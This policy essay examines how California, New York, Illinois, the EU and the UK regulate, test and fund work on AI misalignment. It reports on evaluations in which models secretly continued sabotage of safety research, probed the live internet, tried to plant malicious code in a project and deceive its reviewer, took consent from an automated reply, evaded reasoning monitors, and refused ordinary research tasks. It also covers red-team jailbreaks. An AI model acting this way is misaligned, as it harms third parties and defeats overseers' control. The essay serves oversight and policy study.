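Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill whose final version would have forbidden developers to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. He then convened a group of experts, and the legislature based SB 53 on their report. In a California State Assembly analysis, committee staff described the new bill as much narrower and "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety.

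The text, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), uses the verb "align" only for incentives and legal definitions. The idea is there under other names. Legislators wrote in their findings that catastrophic risks could come from "malfunctions" as well as malicious use, and gave loss of control as an example. They defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

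- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third covers some of the harm that misalignment could cause, but its threshold is very high. The state would have to trace more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one incident, so an assistant that quietly cancelled appointments across a whole country might never reach the threshold.

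A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most incidents covered by the definition require actual harm. The exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that deleted entries from the engineers' log could qualify only if it did so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

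Whether the five runs are a reportable incident therefore depends on why the engineers ran the test. If they wanted to see whether the model would hide a forbidden action, the runs are not reportable. If they were only measuring how well the assistant booked appointments and found the deleted entries by accident, the first condition is probably met. The second probably isn't, because five imaginary cancellations are little evidence of a danger of mass casualties. The same behaviour in a test of software for a power station might be reportable.

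The first condition makes sense because developers who look hard for deception will find more of it, and a duty to report every discovery would penalise the careful ones. But it has the odd result that the more directly a developer tests for misalignment, the less likely it is to report its findings to the state as incidents.

Other duties in SB 53 might cover alignment. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to assess misalignment. The legislature expressly included the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" in this requirement.

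The company's own framework would largely determine whether any of these documents mentioned the five runs, and that framework need only describe thresholds for dangerous *capabilities*. The company could not lawfully make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from the model, but it could probably leave out the surgery test if it honestly thought the test irrelevant to such risks. If an engineer responsible for assessing critical safety risks disagreed, and had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the engineer could tell the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

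SB 53 does not require the developer to fix the model or delay its release. If the developer has committed in its own framework not to release such a model, releasing it would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. Her office said that developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee them. *New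 York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

The amended act has the same basic design as SB 53, and the two were the template for a third law, Illinois's SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). These margins suggest that publishing frameworks and reporting incidents had become uncontroversial, at least in Illinois.

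The example turns out much the same in Illinois as in California. An Illinois General Assembly amendment from May 2026 lists deceptive techniques against the developer among critical safety incidents, in nearly the same words as California's law. Illinois sets tighter deadlines. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that developers must report an incident to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These deadlines don't affect the test result in the example, because developers don't have to report it.

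The main novelty in Illinois's law is an annual compliance audit, which large developers must pay an independent third party to carry out from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. A California State Assembly committee had already proposed adding third-party audits to SB 1047, also from 2028.

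Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a move from self-reporting to verification. The audits should make it harder for a company to describe tests it never ran, or to ignore its own procedures when a deadline approaches. However, a compliance audit tells the state whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good. If the framework required engineers to record the five runs and discuss them at a meeting, and they did, the developer should pass.

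California has also addressed those who check developers' work, in two measures of September 2026. In their 2025 forms, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and a developer could have used its certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Better auditors would be useful, but neither version contained a standard for misalignment, so the developer in the example would still have had no figure to compare its 5% with.

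| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest penalty | Does it forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, using the Code | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable, and the Commission can recall a model |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No, unless the developer's own framework does |
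| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

The state laws may not last in this form, because federal law could override them.

### Companies write the rules they must follow

All four laws rely on a safety framework that the developer writes. This delegation is weaker than in aviation, because under the state laws the developer also more or less sets its own standard.

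In February 2026 Anthropic showed how easily a company can drop a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a new version dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around roadmaps for its safety work and reports on risk. Outsiders may well learn more from these than from the old policy, but neither commits the company to pause development.

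This is the competitive pressure that Dafoe described in 2018. The best defence of the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead. If that is true, it is also a good argument for a rule that binds every company at once, which no company can make on its own.

California's law would not prevent such a change. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. The attorney general can penalise a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but not for breaking one it has already removed.

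This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge to pause risks only its reputation, but breaking the same pledge in a framework under SB 53 could lead to a lawsuit. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive. The company had published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, so the pledge in its voluntary policy may never have been enforceable. But if companies can keep their boldest promises in a separate document from their legal obligations, they can fairly easily avoid being held to those promises in court.

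The European rules are more robust here. A signatory can revise its framework, but it must keep it "state-of-the-art", record how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Measure 4.2 also applies whatever the signatory's policy says, and makes no exception for a signatory whose rivals are close behind. The signatory could still loosen its definition of an acceptable risk, and the Commission would then have to decide whether to object.

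### Is it too early to ask for more?

The usual reply is that legislators were right to leave the method to developers, because nobody knows which methods work. The Code acknowledges in a recital that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge", and it allows companies to use alternatives that do at least as well. If a legislature had ordered every developer to use the best alignment technique of 2023, engineers might still be using it today to comply. Requiring a fixed test would be worse, because developers could train their models to pass it.

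I think this argument is strong against prescribing methods but much weaker against prescribing results. A law could require developers to publish how often a model hid a forbidden action in testing, or to have an outsider repeat the test after any attempted fix, without prescribing any training technique. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act went further and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, also without specifying how to build a safe one.

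Supporters of the lighter laws could answer that an "unreasonable risk" standard only leaves the difficult judgment to a court. A judge would know no better than the engineers whether a rate of 5% was tolerable, and a company might not find out until after it had released the model. That is a drawback, although courts have long applied vague standards of care to new products. The uncertainty might even have encouraged companies to fix the log problem before arguing about the percentage.

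On the whole, legislators did not treat misalignment more leniently than other severe risks. None of the four laws prescribes a method for keeping a model from helping to build a biological weapon. The EU applies the same process to loss of control as to weapons and cyberattacks, and California includes evasion of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference is what developers have to measure. Capability thresholds suit weapons quite well, because a model that can't design a pathogen won't help anyone make one. But two models with the same capabilities can behave differently, for example in whether they delete a log, so these thresholds are less suited to misalignment.

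On the second test, the EU comes closest to what the framing would predict. Developers there must by law assess and reduce systemic risks, the Code lists misalignment as a source of those risks, and the Commission can punish developers that fail to comply. The American states have mostly required developers to describe their own precautions and follow them. Both approaches delegate to developers, and in both the state depends on someone being able to tell whether a developer's account of its model is true.

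## What do state safety institutes test: capabilities, safeguards or alignment?

State institutes have mostly published tests of what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The main exception is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which since 2025 has also published tests of whether models do things nobody asked for. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the British government has staff who can check some of what developers claim about their models, though they can test only the models that developers choose to share.

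### What each kind of test can show

AISI's hardest capability test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

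AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for this test to find out what the models could do without restrictions. The results help officials judge how much damage a criminal could do with such a model, but they don't show whether the model would attack a network without being told to.

In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to misuse a model as a criminal would. A New York Times profile of AISI, which The Indian Express carried, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first but eventually gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports such findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses.

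Safeguard tests have some bearing on alignment, since a developer that trains a model to refuse wants it to refuse. But a model that gives in is still doing what the user asked. Testers learn how much effort an outsider needs to bypass the safeguards, and very little about how the model behaves when no one is trying to bypass them.

A propensity evaluation gives a model an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave. For example, AISI has asked models to help with safety research at a simulated AI company and checked whether they secretly sabotaged the work. This compares what a model does with what its users wanted, without an attacker influencing its behaviour.

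AISI also works on *control*, which limits the harm a model could do if it turned out to be misaligned but does not make the model better aligned. In July 2026 AISI described its attempts to defeat one form of control, the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the institute after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He told the New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the institute at the Bletchley summit that November, and within about three months it had begun testing models before their release.

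In May 2024, AISI published its first technical results, which covered five publicly available language models (AISI, 2024). It examined whether the models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that somebody could misuse, and whether they could act on their own in ways that people might find hard to control. It also tested their safeguards. The question about acting alone concerned capability rather than alignment, because a model that can work unsupervised for hours may still do exactly what its user wants.

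In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gave more attention to crime, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also continued to study how chatbots influence people, which is not usually considered a security subject.

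AISI published more about alignment after its name changed, even though "security" suggests protection from hostile people more than from faulty machines. A month after the change, it set out its approach to technical solutions for loss of control as well as misuse. In November 2025 it published its first alignment evaluations. By a rough count, AISI's blog had no posts on tests or studies of models acting against people's intentions in 2024, one in 2025, and six in the first ten months of 2026. Posts about cyber capabilities still outnumber them.

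The new name probably had little to do with this increase. Models in 2023 could do much less without supervision, so they had fewer opportunities to depart from their instructions, and AISI had less to test.

AISI now describes its work as "Rigorous AI research to enable advanced AI governance" and lists alignment among the solutions it is advancing, next to safeguards and control. This is unusually close to the nesting framing, in which alignment is part of AI governance, because a government body is doing technical work on alignment with the stated purpose of helping governments govern AI.

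### The American institute and the international network

The United States also removed "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In late 2024, before the change, the US institute and AISI had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ahead of their release. CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

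Most of this work concerns capabilities and safeguards. The part about government narratives measures a tendency, but DeepSeek may well have intended it. A model that reliably answers as its developer intends is aligned in the sense used here, even if a foreign government objects to the answers.

By February 2026, the international network that grew out of the Seoul summit had also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' methods but no longer mentions their purpose, safety.

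In July 2025 the network reported on a joint exercise to improve the testing of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. According to AISI, it covered fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. A leak could be a sign of misalignment if the agent gave away private data unprompted, but only of weak safeguards if someone had talked it into doing so. Such exercises are mainly about method, and they should make results from different countries easier to compare.

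Britain passes the third test fairly clearly, since its testers examine what models do without being asked. The published work of CAISI and the network supports the 2018–2020 framing much less strongly.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies already use models in research, including research on making later models safer. A model that secretly did this work badly could make its successors less safe, and people might not notice for a long time. AISI therefore had models act as research assistants at a simulated AI company, with tasks such as adjusting how future models behave.

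*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports the first published round of tests, which covered four models and found no confirmed sabotage. But two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the work. Refusal is also a failure to do what the user wants, but it is much less dangerous than sabotage because a researcher can see it and give the task to somebody else.

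AISI published the next, larger round in April 2026. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios, which differed in the reason for the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the tested model's own continued operation. Each model had to complete the whole task without human help. Other models then graded the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the grades.

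AISI also added a harder test, in which a separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and AISI presented this to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could then point out the problem and correct it, or continue the sabotage.

| Anthropic model | Sabotage it began itself | Sabotage it continued | Reasoning and output differed when it continued |
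|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% of cases |
| Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% | Not applicable |
| Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% of cases |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% of cases |

The last column counts cases in which a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. Mythos Preview did this far more often than the two older models, and AISI does not know why. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, so not every newer model did worse.

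The absence of spontaneous sabotage is good news, but it doesn't rule out sabotage in real use. If AISI had run each scenario once and the scenarios were a fair sample of real research, zero cases in 297 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The scenarios may also have missed the circumstances in which a model would misbehave.

The 7% figure has the opposite weakness. AISI had to start the sabotage to get this result, and a model may rarely face such a situation in practice. It could arise when several models share a project and one takes over another's work. AISI also suspects that a model that continues sabotage may be more likely to begin it elsewhere, though it says the connection is unclear.

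### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI's most striking evidence of misalignment came from a capability test. In July 2026, its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which agents try to solve security challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

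Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 AISI runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35, or about 3%, and took both of its actions in that run. The other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious incident, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American reported that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent directing sustained,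 potentially deceptive behaviour at a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But in other runs, the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still acted outside the permitted limits.

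The agents used the internet access AISI had given them for something it hadn't anticipated, but they did not break out of its *sandbox*, the sealed environment that protects its other systems. In the surgery, the assistant might phone patients and pretend to be the hospital to persuade them to give up their appointments. Its instructions would not have forbidden this, but it would not be what the practice manager had asked for.

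AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time, but has since promised to introduce it.

The incident also makes the kinds of test harder to separate. The staff had set out to measure capability, but they also learned from the transcripts what the models tended to do. Earlier the same month, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An institute that reads its transcripts can therefore learn a good deal about alignment from tests with another purpose.

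### The September simulation

A single incident can't show how often a model will do something, so AISI turned this type of behaviour into a test it could repeat safely. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. The testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, so any attack on an outside target was unprompted.

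AISI used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate everything the tested model encounters, so nothing the model did could reach the real world. In the surgery, this would mean connecting the assistant to a second AI that simulates the booking system, the patients and the hospital. AISI again turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

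GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This weakens the most obvious excuse for the July incident, that nobody had told the agents where to stop.

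GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was a good sign, and with a real supervisor it might have prevented the attack. But treating an automated reply as consent suggests that the model did not really understand why it was supposed to ask.

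OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI's claim concerns its alignment evaluations as a whole, while AISI tested specifically for a type of failure that had already occurred. A model could improve on average and still get worse in one dangerous kind of situation. An independent tester is valuable partly because it can look for such exceptions, which a developer has less reason to emphasise.

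AISI's approach works best for failures already seen. The institute thinks it could extend the method considerably, but says that how to find new kinds of failure remains an urgent and open technical question.

### Models that recognise a test

All four models in the April study could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. This doesn't prove that they noticed during the tests or behaved differently as a result. But it means that AISI cannot rule out that a model behaves well only when it is being tested.

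The error could also go in the other direction, because a model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. In July the targets were real, but AISI could not be certain when the agent understood this, and described the evidence as mixed. So if a model recognises a test, testers can't tell from that alone whether its true rate of misbehaviour is higher or lower than the one they measured.

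Testers can look for clues in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, as AISI did when it measured disguised sabotage. This method may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when it had instructed them to try.

### Testing by invitation

AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. These give it access before release and sometimes allow it to turn off safeguards that ordinary users can't. The system started slowly after Bletchley but was working much better by April 2026, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

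That September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had said only a set of American organisations could use. He said AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the reported request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before its partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells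 OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The Americans' reason is easy to understand if a model can find weaknesses in important networks. But they treated testing as a way of sharing a dangerous capability, and the restriction they requested would also have kept British testers from finding out whether the model was aligned.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named one, Gemini 4 Argon from Google, a company the reported request did not mention. The Indian Express noted that he did not list all the others, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this was true at least for OpenAI. Narayan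 warned that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Is voluntary access good enough?

Sunak defends AISI on the grounds that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and its record partly supports him. AISI has roughly 100 technical staff, far more money than CAISI, and enough goodwill from companies to obtain models before their public release. It has also published results that embarrassed those companies, so relying on them for voluntary access has not obviously stopped it from publishing unfavourable findings.

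Critics in the New York Times profile point out that AISI has no regulatory power, receives no information about how developers train the leading models, and keeps much of its research private. The lack of training information is a particular problem for alignment, because when a model passes a sabotage test, AISI can't easily tell whether the developer has changed the model's general behaviour or trained it on situations that resemble the test. The secrecy may be easier to defend, since publishing a way round a model's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop, but that concern applies less to reporting how often a model disobeyed.

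Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI highly effective but think it can no longer take early access to models for granted. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and to do more research on topics such as identifying agents and tracing what they do. This would give AISI useful work if companies stopped sharing models. That work wouldn't replace tests of the newest models, because new failures may appear there first, as the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra suggests.

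Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models, much as the European Commission can already demand access. This would help when a company preferred not to cooperate, but it would have helped less in September, when the objection reportedly came from the American government. Even a law that made testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to organisations in the United States.

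## Who pays for alignment research, and how much comes from states?

An institute can catch a model sabotaging research, but someone still has to work out how to build models that don't. Companies do much of that work with their own models and money. Governments have started to pay for some of it, and Britain has made the most visible effort.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, on 30 July 2025. It had more than £15 million in funding, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for a share of up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits, and private investors would back startups working on alignment. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, called alignment "under-resourced"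 and said progress was too slow for the pace of AI development.

UK AISI received over 800 applications for the funding, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Irving wrote on social media that about 100 were very promising, but that the fund was £13–17 million short. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders then joined, and £12 million of new money brought the total to £27 million.

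In February 2026 AISI awarded its first 60 grants for alignment research, to projects in eight countries. Ministers announced them as the Delhi summit was ending, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The summit's declaration left out alignment.

AISI scored each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice. Fewer than 8% of all applicants got a grant, compared with about 60% of those shortlisted. Some of the 41 shortlisted applicants who were rejected may have failed on quality, so it is unclear how much good work went unfunded.

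UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals: to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. In the surgery, booking software that blocks any cancellation the receptionist hasn't approved would serve the first goal, and an assistant that never attempts such a cancellation would serve the second. Only the second goal is alignment in the strict sense, while the first is what AISI elsewhere calls control. The announcements don't divide the £27 million between the two, so the fund's name may overstate how much of it pays for alignment.

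### What the money buys

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system called Scientist AI. The system tracks the source of each piece of web data and how trustworthy that source is, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up bad habits from human conversation. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language that people can read, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. In the surgery, a system like this might predict that cancelling appointments would shorten the list without treating anybody, but it would not have shortening the list as a goal.

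The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on incentives and information. They plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what its designers should let it remember. For example, a clinic's AI assistant that remembers every request might learn that the receptionist approves anything on Friday afternoons, and could exploit this. An assistant that forgets each request could not, but it would also forget which patients can't come on Tuesdays.

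Bergemann and Morris's project makes it hard to separate alignment from governance. They hope to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems, and to give policymakers tools for governing how those systems behave. AISI also told applicants that it welcomed non-technical proposals if they fitted its priorities. A fund with "alignment" in its name is paying for some safety work and some governance work, which Dafoe's footnote treated as exclusive categories.

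Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Many different sets of numbers can do equally well on the training examples, and engineers find it hard to predict which set training will produce. One version of the surgery's assistant might have learned to fill empty slots and another to delete patients. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and eventually to steer. The researchers will also test whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, developers could use it to build more capable models as well as better-behaved ones, and the fund will have paid for research that companies might have funded anyway.

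Another grant addresses a weakness in AISI's own tests, which is that models may detect them. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would support five full-time researchers for two years to study how models detect that they are being tested. The researchers will publish their benchmarks and methods openly.

### The second round that AISI postponed

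In February 2026, the British government and AISI both said that a second funding round would open that summer, and AISI still expected this in March, according to its website. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

The simplest explanation is that a second round would have needed new contributions. AISI says the first round awarded everything the fund had raised, which was over £27 million.

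AISI also lost some of the people who ran the fund. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and would move back to California and start a non-profit for alignment research. 80,000 Hours later introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. Resolution's founding team includes other researchers from AISI's Alignment Team, which had reviewed the applications with him. Their departure would have made another round harder to run, but no published source connects it to the decision.

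The delay matters because these grants are short. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme overall. Many teams will finish before another round opens, if one does. A university can't easily keep a specialist on staff in the hope of a grant that has no date. AISI had also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply in later rounds.

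Resolution argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before training a superintelligence, that things will go well. It wants to find stronger grounds by combining theory with heavily automated research. The group needs donors, so it has an interest in finding company research inadequate. But if it is even partly right, a gap in public funding most harms the theoretical work that companies have less reason to do.

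The departures also weaken the best evidence that governments came to treat alignment as part of AI governance, which was that Britain employed its own alignment researchers. A state can lose that capacity quickly when a few people leave.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Britain's largest programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, an earlier project from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts its budget at £59 million, announced in 2024. That is more than twice the Alignment Project's eventual total.

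ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would let another AI act only if it could prove that the action was very unlikely to cause a forbidden outcome. The proof would rely on a precise definition of those outcomes and a mathematical model of the setting in which the other AI was going to work. In the surgery, this would require a model of how cancelled appointments affect patients. If the model left out the fact that a missed heart check can be fatal, the gatekeeper could produce a valid proof that a deadly cancellation was safe.

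ARIA first placed the programme in a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* now puts it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere" and lists teams working on formal verification, category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and how to fit the technology into society.

In September 2026 ARIA opened a call that moved further from the original idea. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes funding for teams that build security-critical software with proofs that a computer checks step by step. The teams will use AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too much work. They will build in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break each system. ARIA set a first deadline of 31 October and promised decisions by 30 November.

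AI is now mainly the tool here, and the proofs protect ordinary software. This could still help with misalignment. If engineers could prove that only an administrator's key can delete an entry from the surgery's log, the assistant could not erase the record of its cancellations, even if it were misaligned. But it might still make the cancellations, and the same proof would protect the log equally well from a human intruder. Much of the £59 million may therefore go to cybersecurity. That may be a sensible use of the money, given what agents did on the live internet in July 2026, but it is weaker evidence that the state took on alignment.

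### Other public money

The US National Science Foundation acted before either British body. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million partly funded by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It asked for ways to ensure the safety of systems that learn from data. These include self-driving cars and robots as well as chatbots, so only some of the money went to problems that alignment researchers would recognise as their own.

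Canada's main contribution is small but well documented. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that joined the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with federal and provincial backing. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing time and expert support. The four projects bring the total in the Canadian institute's research programme at CIFAR to sixteen.

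Two of the four address questions that the surgery example raised. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether corrective training can be trusted to fix a misbehaving model, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. The answer would matter to a company that retrained its assistant after finding deleted log entries, and to the officials reading its report.

Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, they would need about three million runs without a failure. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day could fail ten times a day. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools for rare events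 that other fields already use but language model testers mostly don't.

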